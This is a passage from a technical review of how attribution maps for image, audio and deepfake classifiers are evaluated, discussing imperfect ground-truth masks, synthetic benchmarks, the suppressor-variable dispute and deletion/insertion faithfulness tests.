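Even a precise mask of the right object may not show what a model used. According to the DFKI catalogue, every comparison with a mask assumes that if the model's prediction is correct, the model reached it in the intended way. This assumption fails when the model has learned a misleading cue or when there are several valid ways to reach the answer. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) adds that training does not force a model to use every informative feature. If two features carry the same information,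 the model may ignore one of them, and a correct map will then score worse against a mask that includes both.

Brain scans may be an example. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that distinguished three types of tumour with 97.9% accuracy, and compared attribution maps with outlines of the tumours. They report lift, which is mass accuracy divided by the share of the image inside the outline, so a uniform map scores 1. Their own method's median lift was 4.20 on meningiomas but only 1.73 on gliomas, although the two types were about the same size.

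They suggest the lower scores on gliomas come from the classifier. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, so the classifier may respond to changes outside the outline. A faithful map of a glioma would then get a low score. They did not test this, and the maps may just be worse for gliomas. The eight other techniques they tried also scored lower on gliomas, which suggests a common cause, but the techniques are closely related and could share a weakness.

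Detectors of synthetic speech provide more direct evidence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to three detectors with similar error rates (4.0% to 5.3%). Three researchers with experience of synthetic speech then spent about 40 hours describing the sounds that each map highlighted in 100 recordings. The maps for AASIST often peaked in silences, those for CA-MHFA peaked at particular phonemes, and those for SLS peaked at the edges of words. In one synthetic recording that all three classified correctly with high confidence, the maps peaked at an "s", at an "e", and at the end of a word with the silence after it.

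These differences could come from the maps, so the team also altered the recordings' internal representations, replacing most of the information about each silence with the average for silences in genuine speech. AASIST then accepted 99.99% of synthetic recordings as genuine, up from 4.06%, and SLS accepted 47.01%, up from 3.98%. CA-MHFA barely changed, from 5.26% to 5.50%. AASIST could still separate real from synthetic speech almost as well as before if the team reset its threshold, so the change mostly shifted its scores. Still, the test shows that AASIST, unlike CA-MHFA, depends on the silences.

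The evidence that CA-MHFA relies on phonemes is weaker. When Staněk and his co-authors smoothed over the loudest phonemes, CA-MHFA's error rate hardly changed (5.26% to 5.17%), while AASIST's rose from 4.06% to 17.81%. They suggest that CA-MHFA switched to using the remaining consonants and word edges.

A mask of the silences would be roughly right for AASIST and wrong for CA-MHFA, even though both detectors perform the same task on the same recordings. No single mask can be correct for both, even in principle. The usual precaution of scoring only correct and confident predictions, which the DFKI catalogue recommends, does not help here because all three detectors were correct and confident in the example recording.

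### Evidence all over the input

Some evidence has no specific location in a recording. Staněk and colleagues found that the highest scores for AASIST and SLS were usually scattered across the recording, and that all three detectors mistook the effects of heavy compression for signs of synthesis. Compression affects the entire file, so the only correct mask for such a mistake would cover the whole recording, and every map would score perfectly against it.

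The clearest demonstration comes from image inpainting, in which a generator repaints one region of a photograph. That region can fail as a mask for a detector of edited images, because many generators compress the entire photograph into a smaller set of numbers and redraw all of it from them. The redrawn background looks the same but carries a faint trace. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested whether detectors depend on this trace by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region. The performance of 14 detectors and two commercial services fell towards chance. The test used 30,000 sets of images, each containing a real photograph, its inpainted version and the version with the background restored.

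So for most of these detectors, the mask of the edited region marks the wrong place. The mask was exact and required no labeling, so better annotation could not have prevented this.

### Forged review photographs

Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators can now forge. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such forgeries and asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence when a customer appeals. They used 169,751 product-review photographs and 16,776 images they made with ten generators.

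The team's first detector scored 0.9999 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. However, the real photographs were WebP files and the generated images were JPEG files. When the team converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format. They then trained a second detector on generated images converted to WebP, and it learned to recognise the conversion. It gave generated images in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. The team selected a third detector, trained after real and generated images had gone through the same final conversion, which reached 0.892 on files in their original formats.

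One evaluation used 368 local edits as a reference for attribution maps. Each came with the original photograph, the edited version and a mask of the region that the editing tool was supposed to change. The generator GPT Image 2 inserted an object in 183 cases, and the generators Flux and Bria repainted a region in the other 185. Nobody had to draw masks by hand, so the effort of making them was not the problem.

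The editing tools often changed more than the requested region. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited image with its original and measured how much of the changed area lay outside the mask. The median was 34.5% for GPT Image 2, 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. In 37 of the 368 edits, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. Colours outside the mask also typically differed slightly from the original, by 1.58 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 59.0 inside. Lossy compression of the images could explain these slight differences, but so could a trace left by the generator across the whole picture.

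To find out what a good score on these masks is worth, the team also scored three trivial controls made without using the detector: a map of random scores, a blob in the centre of the picture, and a map highlighting the edges of objects. They compared the controls with 15 attribution techniques on 200 of the edits. The table shows the controls and three of the techniques. Occlusion blurs one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the detector's score falls. The region ensemble, which the team developed, combines three maps over groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

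| Map | Pixel average precision | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Advantage over random map in the deletion test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.168 | – |
| Centre blob | 0.462 | 0.560 | 0.216 | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) |
| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.650 | 0.252 | +0.015 (−0.009 to +0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.605 | 0.287 | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.207 | +0.119 (+0.088 to +0.158) |
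| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.226 | +0.155 (+0.124 to +0.193) |

Pixel average precision ranks all pixels by score. For each pixel in the mask, it takes the share of pixels ranked so far that are in the mask, then averages these shares. The deletion test is the faithfulness score from the previous section, with a blur as the fill. The last column is the average fall in the detector's score minus the fall for a random map.

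The centre blob matched the best technique on pixel average precision and scored far above occlusion and integrated gradients. In the pointing game, the edge map beat every technique that produced a usable map for all 200 edits. The blob did well because many edits were large and central, which is also why Zhang and colleagues' centre control did well. On the 58 edits that covered between 1% and 5% of the picture, the region ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290, but on the eight largest edits the blob led with 0.925 to 0.743.

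In the deletion test, by contrast, 12 of the 17 non-random maps clearly beat the random one, but the blob and the edge map did not. Integrated gradients passed, even though its pixel average precision was about the same as the random map's. Some maps that contain no information about the detector therefore scored highest against the masks, while a map of parts that affected the detector's score came close to the lowest.

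The team also ran the deletion test on the second detector, which had learned to recognise their file conversion. No map clearly beat random on the edited photographs. The detector had classified 96 of the 100 as real, and its output hardly changed whatever the test removed. The test of the selected detector used 200 edits, so the larger sample may explain part of the contrast. But on 60 fully generated images for each detector, two of 13 maps beat random on the second detector and eight of 17 did on the selected one. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of attribution techniques depends on the detector as much as on the techniques.

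The selected detector has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It recognised only 75 of the 200 edits and classified the other 125 photographs as real. For those 125, a mask of the edit can't show what led the detector to answer "generated", because it didn't give that answer. When the team scored every missed edit as zero, the region ensemble's pixel average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the blob's fell to 0.175.

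Kuturin and colleagues make only modest claims about the maps that passed. They filled every deletion on the selected detector with a blur. When they replaced the blur with an average colour on the second detector, the advantage of their region-based maps changed from negative to positive, although neither result was distinguishable from zero. They regard beating a trivial control as a minimum requirement, not proof of faithfulness, and they did not test whether the maps help anyone judge an appeal.

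### The circularity argument

Cai and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a paradox. Judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want the explanation because they lack that knowledge. A test of faithfulness needs a mask of the parts of the recording that the model used. Anyone who knew enough to draw that mask would not need an attribution map, so the mask is missing whenever a map is needed.

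Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Annotators can mark where a tumour is, but there are no annotations of attribution, because the evidence is internal to the model and need not coincide with the tumour. Asking people to judge the maps doesn't help either, since, as Cai and colleagues note, people have little insight into the model's internals.

The paradox rules out comparing a map directly with a true mask, because a complete mask cannot be prepared in advance, but particular claims about the model can still be tested. Checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding it. If a map suggests that AASIST relies on silences, someone who did not know this beforehand can change the silences and see whether the score moves. This test needs no mask, and the map can fail it. A positive result shows that silences affect the score but leaves open what else does.

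A developer can also avoid this circularity by choosing a technique on a model whose workings are already known, then applying it to other models. When Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the happy recordings, they knew what the classifier had learned before they explained it. The weakness is that the technique must work equally well on models whose cues nobody planted, and the two photograph detectors show how much results can change between models trained for the same task.

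### Ranking techniques with an imperfect mask

The main reply to all of these objections comes from Bolaños and colleagues, who concluded from trimming the drum clips' masks that an inaccurate mask can still rank techniques correctly.

Mass accuracy shows exactly when this works. Let T be the parts that the model really used and P the imperfect mask. For a map with no negative scores, adjusted to add up to 1:

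Mass accuracy against P = mass accuracy against T − weight on parts of T outside P + weight on parts of P outside T

In the bark clip, suppose the classifier used only segments 6 and 7, so the map's true mass accuracy is 0.60. Annotator A's mask contains both segments and adds segments 8 and 9, which hold 0.10 of the weight, so the score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Annotator B's mask omits segment 6, which holds 0.40, and adds segments 8, 9 and 10, which hold 0.20, so the score is 0.60 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.40.

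An error in the mask does not harm a ranking if it shifts every technique's score by about the same amount. Two techniques swap places when the error favors the worse one by more than the gap between their true scores. The drum test varied only one kind of error, a mask that is too large. Bolaños and her co-authors left out masks that miss part of the evidence because they assumed that this does not happen.

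For event detection, it is often reasonable to assume that the detector's evidence lies inside the mask, so a mask around the event can probably distinguish a good technique from a poor one. This assumption is doubtful for the photograph detectors. The median edit covered 8.4% of the picture, so if a detector responds to a trace across the whole picture, most of its evidence lies outside the mask. The term for missed evidence is then large, and it is largest for the maps that describe the detector best.

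A simple way to check whether a mask can rank attribution techniques is to score trivial controls alongside them. If a blob in the middle of the picture or a map of the loudest moments does as well as the techniques, the score reflects where objects usually are, and its ranking of the techniques can't be trusted. The AudioSet clips pass this check with integrated gradients, since Dumpis and Virtanen's maps overlapped the events about twice as well as random or loudness maps did. The edited photographs fail it when scored by both pixel average precision and the pointing game. Passing is only limited evidence that a mask is usable, because a technique can beat the controls by finding the marked object in recordings where the model relied on something else.

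## Building data in which the important parts are known

When masks are missing, many researchers build data for which they know the correct mask. They place a feature that should determine the answer in the input, such as a shape in a noisy picture, and record its location. They then train a model on this data and check whether an attribution map highlights the feature. Clark and colleagues doubt that other tests can fully replace this one. They cite a survey in which one in three papers on explanation techniques contained only anecdotal evidence, and they consider faithfulness tests potentially circular.

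### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS from tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. Each picture has 64 × 64 grey pixels. The software draws a T-shaped or L-shaped tetromino, blurs its edges slightly and mixes it with a background:

picture = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

The weight α sets how clearly the shape stands out. The mask contains every pixel that the blurred shape covers. There are four tasks, each with two classes:

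- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The mask covers both places, because a missing T is as informative as an L.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes in the same places, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every picture. In one class they both brighten the background or both darken it, and in the other class one brightens it while the other darkens it.

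Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, the same noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and photographs. This gives twelve sets of 40,000 pictures. The team trained a linear model (on the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and chose α so that the models reached about 80% accuracy or more.

They then compared sixteen attribution techniques, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, with four trivial controls: two edge-detecting filters, random scores, and the picture itself used as a map. The results varied so much between tasks and networks that they could not name a best technique, and the controls often did as well as the techniques. On the smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly every technique in the moving and XOR tasks. Two networks with similar accuracy could also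 produce very different maps.

The edge filter did well partly because of the design. The networks needed a much stronger shape to solve the moving task than the linear one, with α at 0.575 on independent noise against 0.03. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such conspicuous shapes are unlike most real objects. A sharp outline on a smooth background is also what an edge filter detects. The result is still a warning about the score, because if a filter scores higher than a technique, the technique's score doesn't show that its map contains any information about the network.

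Most techniques did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as the team had predicted. When neighbouring pixels share their noise, a network can use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. The outside pixel is then a suppressor variable. The techniques often gave such pixels high scores, which the benchmark counted as errors.

### The dispute over suppressor variables

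*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the simplest case. One channel records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the noise, x₂ = d. The best model computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which recovers the signal perfectly.

Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and average zero, and the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal. In one recording the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, so x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the attributions in the table.

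| Channel | Correlation with the signal | Weight in the model | Attribution | Output if the channel is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (signal + noise) | 0.32 | +1 | 4 | −3 |
| x₂ (noise) | 0 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

Clark and colleagues would call x₂ unimportant because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the answer or linked to it by construction, and x₂ is neither. Someone who knew only x₂ could predict the signal no better than by guessing. When attributions are taken as absolute values, x₂ still gets 3/7 (43%) of the total, which counts as a false positive. Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the harm with a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A map that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to suspect the healthy one.

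The opposite answer is that x₂ is important because the model uses it. Without x₂, the output in the example rises from 1 to 4. Over many recordings, the best prediction from x₁ alone explains only 10% of the variation in the signal, while both channels together explain all of it. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the second sensor fails needs a map that includes that sensor. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes this view and defines its ground truth as the features that influence a network's output.

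The first answer is harder to apply to the XOR task than it looks. Each shape brightens the background in half of the pictures of each class, so no pixel of either shape is associated with the label by itself, and the two shapes determine the label only together. But x₁ and x₂ also determine the signal only together, so a rule that admits joint associations would admit x₂ as well. The two cases differ because the label determines how the shapes appear, whereas the noise in x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Someone working with an ordinary recording, rather than data they built themselves, usually doesn't know this.

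Whether an attribution map should highlight background pixels that a network uses depends on what the map is for, and no experiment on the model can settle that. A benchmark's designers choose one answer when they define its mask. On XAI-TRIS, a technique loses points for correctly reporting that a network uses background pixels.

### Removing suppressors from the map

Gjølbye and colleagues designed a technique, PatternLocal, to satisfy the first definition. It starts with a surrogate such as LIME's. It then takes real training examples that resemble the input being explained and measures how each feature varies together with the surrogate's output ỹ:

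aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Nearby examples count more, and λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. In the two-channel case with λ = 0, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, because the noise does not vary with the recovered signal. The team also proved that a suppressor gets exactly zero in a small non-linear problem, where the gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP generally give it a nonzero score.

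On the XAI-TRIS pictures, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution techniques in the XOR and moving tasks, except that with moving shapes on smoothed noise it only matched the edge filters or did worse. Tuning may also have helped PatternLocal, which had four adjustable settings while LIME had one. For each technique with adjustable settings, the team tried 200 combinations and kept the one whose maps came closest to the true masks on a separate set of pictures. Developers can't tune this way on ordinary recordings, which have no masks.

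The team's second test used brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions added by software. A network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the earth mover's distance, as a share of the largest possible distance, and the share of the attribution map's weight that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Technique | Distance, whole map | Weight outside, whole map | Distance, top regions only | Weight outside, top regions only |
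|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal performs best only on distance, and only when the evaluator discards scores below 0.9 on a scale normalised to 1. Gjølbye and colleagues defend that cut-off as more realistic because users often look only at the strongest regions. Even so, integrated gradients put more of its strongest scores inside the lesions than PatternLocal did, though its results varied widely between scans. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

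PatternLocal also compares each input with similar training examples, so a feature has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them. Gjølbye and colleagues say that this holds for standardised medical scans but may fail for natural images and user-generated content. Recordings made outside controlled conditions have the same problem, because what happens three seconds into one clip doesn't correspond to what happens three seconds into another.

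### Soundscapes mixed from separate sounds

The equivalent for sound is to mix a scene from isolated recordings and log when each one was inserted. Dumpis and Virtanen generated ten-second scenes with one to three household sounds each, such as a dog, running water or a vacuum cleaner. The sounds came from an existing collection, lasted between 0.25 and 4.2 seconds and began at random moments. Each was 15 to 25 decibels louder than the background, so it was easy to hear.

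The classifier was a network pretrained on AudioSet and then frozen, with a new output layer trained to recognise the ten kinds of sound from whole-clip labels. The training set had 823 scenes and the test set 97. Integrated gradients were computed only for classes to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.5, so the evaluation excludes sounds the classifier missed.

For comparison, they trained two detectors that score each moment, one using whole-clip labels and the other using exact event times. F1 in the table combines precision and recall over 100 ms frames.

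| Source of the scores | Mean IoU | F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.52 | 82.6% |
| Detector trained on whole-clip labels | 0.42 | 0.55 | 97.3% |
| Detector trained on event times | 0.45 | 0.58 | 97.9% |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 0.30 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 0.24 | 15.9% |

Dumpis and Virtanen conclude that integrated gradients performs almost as well as the detector trained on whole-clip labels. But when each system uses its own best cut-off, integrated gradients still scores 0.39, while the detectors score 0.54 and 0.65. Dumpis and Virtanen do not explain why the detectors score so much lower in the table.

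The most likely reason is that the table uses one cut-off for everything, the 56th percentile, which worked best for integrated gradients. The scores for individual classes fit this explanation. All three systems score almost the same on electric shavers (0.67, 0.66 and 0.66) and on dishes (0.20, 0.20 and 0.24), as expected if the cut-off largely determined the result. The 56th percentile highlights 44% of every clip, or 4.4 seconds, however long the sound is, so a single sound of 0.25 seconds cannot score above 0.06, while one of 4.2 seconds can reach 0.95. Dumpis and Virtanen attribute the better scores on continuous sounds to the sounds themselves and to how the classifier pools its responses over time, but the fixed share of highlighted frames could produce much of this pattern.

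The peaks come from a chart of IoU against the cut-off. The best detector reaches its peak of 0.65 at the 28th percentile, which is impossible if the cut-off is a percentile of the frames. A random map's highest point fell inside the event 28.3% of the time, so events must fill about 28% of a clip. A cut-off at the 28th percentile should highlight 72% of the frames, so even if those frames included the entire event, the average IoU could not exceed 28/72, or 0.39. The chart probably applies some other rule to the detectors, perhaps a threshold on the probability they output.

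Neither comparison of IoU is secure, then. The pointing game needs no cut-off, and there integrated gradients is clearly behind both detectors.

The loudness control also scores suspiciously low. Each scene has at most three sounds, all well above the background, so the loudest moment should fall in the right sound roughly a third of the time, not 15.9%. Averaging over classes may explain some of the difference. The random control is the safer comparison, and integrated gradients easily beats it on all three scores.

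### Mosaics of images from different classes

A mosaic contains only real photographs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends a design in which four photographs form a two-by-two grid. Two show the class being explained, such as tabby cats, and two show other classes, such as sports cars. The evaluator generates an attribution map for "tabby" and computes the share of positive attribution that falls on the cat photographs, which is 0.5 for a uniform map.

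Fresz and colleagues also use negative attributions, which should fall on the other photographs. Suppose the cat photographs receive 60 units of positive attribution and 10 of negative, and the car photographs receive 20 of positive and 30 of negative. Precision is then 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. Specificity, the share of attribution on the car photographs that is negative, is 30/(30 + 20) = 0.60. Only techniques that return negative values can be scored this way.

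An edge filter has no advantage here, since all four photographs have edges. The mask requires only a label for each whole photograph, and the classifier needs no retraining. But the test is coarse, because a map that highlights the sofa behind the cat scores as well as one that highlights the cat.

The design assumes that the evidence for a class appears only in the photographs of that class. One mosaic shown by Fresz and colleagues combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, two breeds with the same black, white and brown coat. A classifier could reasonably find evidence for one breed in a photograph of the other, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points. Fresz and colleagues also describe work by another group that avoids this problem by giving the network a separate output layer for each part of the grid. The output for one part cannot depend on the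 others, so any attribution outside that part must be wrong. However, the maps then no longer explain the original classifier.

### Real and forged footage recombined

This can be done more precisely for forgery detectors, because a forged video often comes with the genuine one it was made from. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) used software that labels the parts of a face to find the eyes, nose and mouth in the genuine video. For each part, they made a new video that takes its pixels from the forgery inside that part and from the genuine video everywhere else, so the mask of the forged area is exact. They scored attribution maps by the share of weight inside the mask and by how many of the 100 highest-scoring pixels fell there.

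The method works only if the two videos line up in time and position, which excluded some pairs. It solves the problem Kuturin and colleagues found in edited photographs, where the editing tool often changed pixels outside the requested region. However, the detector may no longer detect the forgery, since most image detectors fell towards chance in the earlier test that restored the genuine background.

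Baldassarre and colleagues used the same attribution technique throughout and used the scores mainly to compare detectors. A transformer network, which can relate distant parts of a video from its first layer, separated real from forged videos better than a convolutional network did (an AUC of 0.964 against 0.890), and its maps had more weight inside the forged area. The researchers suggest that the better detector had learned more about the traces of manipulation.

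They also concede that a detector might compare a forged smiling mouth with genuine frowning eyes, in which case the eyes are part of the evidence. They still treat the forged area as the right answer, since a person who asks why a video is fake expects to see the manipulation. This is the same dispute as the one over suppressors, because the detector needs the eyes even though they are not fake.

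In *GRIDEX*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) made masks for synthetic speech by comparing genuine recordings with re-created versions. A vocoder, which turns a description of speech into sound, produced the re-created versions with the same voice, words and timing. The team subtracted one spectrogram from the other, divided the difference by the strength of the genuine one, and marked the 5% of points with the largest relative difference. The method does not extend to speech generated from text, because that speech would not line up with any genuine recording.

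Do and colleagues caution that people may not be able to hear a large difference. A detector may not use it either, because they computed the mask without using a detector. The three marked regions, out of 16 in each spectrogram, were fairly stable across recordings for some vocoders and much less so for others. Two recordings typically shared two of the three regions for the most stable vocoder, and closer to one for the least stable.

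### Making sure that the model uses the planted part

All of these designs fix what is in the data, but training does not force a model to use all of it, as Cai and colleagues noted. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data without using the objects at the centre.

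*AttributionLab* addresses this by setting the network's weights by hand. The main network identifies the most common colour among several patches in a picture. Its first layers contain one detector per colour, which outputs 1 for an exact match of the red, green and blue values and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matches, so every pixel of a patch matters equally. The final step turns the counts into probabilities that sum to 1, so pixels of a rival colour lower the answer's probability. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, comparable in size to a small ordinary image classifier.

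The test exposed a fault in DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Its maps highlighted the coloured patches correctly but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to adjacent pixels of nearly the same colour. With a trained network, nobody could have been sure this was wrong.

Another way to guarantee that the planted part matters is to compute a change to the input that alters the model's answer. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) did this with a network that detects singing. An algorithm searched for an adversarial perturbation, the smallest change to a short excerpt of music that would switch the network's answer between "singing" and "no singing". The network classified the original excerpt correctly and the changed one incorrectly, so the change must be the cause.

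The team divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles and used LIME to identify the ones that explained the wrong answer. They then added the perturbation to the original excerpt only in LIME's top three rectangles. This reproduced the wrong answer in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the direction of the change and the type of attack. For almost any number of rectangles, choosing those where the perturbation was largest worked better than choosing those LIME ranked highest.

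In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers drew visible symbols on the spectrograms until the network classified them as containing singing, and LIME highlighted the symbols. That result alone would have suggested that LIME works.

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, made the test stricter by keeping only 52 excerpts in which changing a single rectangle was enough to flip the answer. LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of them. This is better than a random choice, which would be right in one case in 20, but a user who trusted LIME's top rectangle would be misled more often than not.

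LIME may have failed partly because it measures a different effect from the one the experiment tests. LIME replaces a whole rectangle, music and perturbation together, and records the effect on the output, while the experiment adds or removes only the perturbation. LIME could therefore rank a rectangle full of singing above one with a faint planted change and still correctly measure the effect of removing the singing. The results count against using LIME to find the cause of an adversarial error, but they are weaker evidence about its ability to find a bark.

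### Whether the results carry over to natural recordings

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that a technique that fails in a controlled environment can't be relied on outside it. They treat their test as a search for counterexamples. If a technique fails on one network, that disproves the claim that it works on every network of that kind, but passing proves nothing general. The argument is sound for universal claims, but a developer usually wants to know whether a technique works on one particular classifier, and a failure on a hand-made colour counter is little evidence about that.

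Failures on one built dataset do not always carry over to another. The Laplace filter beat nearly every technique on the moving tetrominoes with smoothed noise, but on the brain scans with inserted lesions, integrated gradients beat it on all four scores. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filter's earlier success to the sharp lines of the shapes. Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark like theirs could lead someone to reject a technique that is fit for its purpose.

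The ranking of techniques also changes between sound and images, so a ranking from one kind of data is a poor guide to another. Hoedt and colleagues repeated their experiments with five image classifiers and several techniques. For singing, LIME did worse than picking the largest perturbations. For photographs, every technique at least roughly matched that control, and LIME was usually the best when the regions followed the outlines of objects. With three regions, those selected with LIME flipped the answer in 38% to 69% of cases, depending on the classifier, compared with 22% to 52% for integrated gradients.

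Some evidence from natural speech is more favourable. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) tested versions of LIME on a phoneme recogniser, using TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud. For the best version, the three highest-ranked segments included the correct stretch of audio in 96% of cases. This is an easier test than finding Hoedt's single rectangle, because any of the three segments could match and the target was an audible speech sound. The study could not extend the test to whole words, because an output word may depend on distant parts of the sentence and on what the system has learned about language.

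Dumpis and Virtanen ask for tests on real recordings and quieter sounds, since the sound events they used stood out clearly from the background. Adding evidence to natural material, such as lesions to real brain scans or coughs to emotional speech, comes closest to a realistic test in which the important parts are known.

The benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues includes both synthetic drum sequences and natural clips, so it allows a partial comparison. A developer who chose a technique using only the drums would have picked the right surrogate for the natural clips but the wrong fill.

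## Measuring how the model reacts when parts are removed

Annotated events and planted shapes come from outside the model, so the model may have relied on something else. Many researchers therefore use the model's own behaviour as the reference. Bolaños and colleagues, for example, blanked out the segments each map ranked highest and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Such a perturbation test needs no ground-truth mask, so it works on any recording the model accepts, including the ones it gets wrong.

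Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case a box around the car would be the wrong reference. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give an example where an outline of the object would also be wrong. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks the strokes on its left side, so some of the evidence lies on blank paper.

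### Removing and restoring segments in order

A deletion test removes parts one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each step. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over many inputs:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k parts) ]

Here f is the model's score for the class and L is the number of removals. Petsiuk and colleagues use the area under the same curve, which they call deletion, and lower is better. For their insertion score, they start from an empty or blurred input, restore the parts in the map's order and take the area under the rising curve, so higher is better.

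Deletion = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ f(x without its top k parts)

Insertion = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ f(only the top k parts of x)

In the invented bark clip, the four segments with the highest attributions are 6, 7, 15 and 10. Suppose the classifier's score for "dog" is 0.90 on the intact clip and 0.05 on a silent clip. The table compares the bark map's order with a poor order (15, 3, 6, 7), which starts with two unimportant segments.

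| Segments removed or restored | Removing, bark map | Removing, poor order | Restoring, bark map | Restoring, poor order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For the bark map, the four removals lower the score by 0.35, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.56, a mean drop of 0.49. For the poor order, the mean drop is 0.225. The AOPC formula also counts step zero, where nothing has changed, so it gives 0.392 for the bark map and 0.18 for the poor order. The insertion scores are 0.59 and 0.30. After four removals, the model's scores are close (0.34 and 0.40) because both orders have removed segments 6 and 7. The bark map does better because its order puts those segments first.

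These numbers are hard to interpret alone, because the model changes its prediction for some inputs after any four removals but keeps it for others after almost any removal. Samek and colleagues therefore compared each technique with removal in random order. They replaced 100 small squares, 15.7% of each photograph, with random values, and repeated this ten times for 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, did best. Members of the team had helped develop it. Maps based on plain gradients did worse than the random order on one collection. Good maps beat the random order by less on cluttered scenes than on pictures of objects, because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere.

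The result also depends on how far evaluators continue the removal and what they put in place of the removed pixels. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), evaluators usually remove every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region barely affects a good classifier, so they delete with a constant colour. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, because an oval patch on a plain background can look like a balloon.

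*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original picture, while insertion starts far from it. Even so, a clip with holes in it is unlike the classifier's training data, so the holes themselves may cause part of any drop in the classifier's score.

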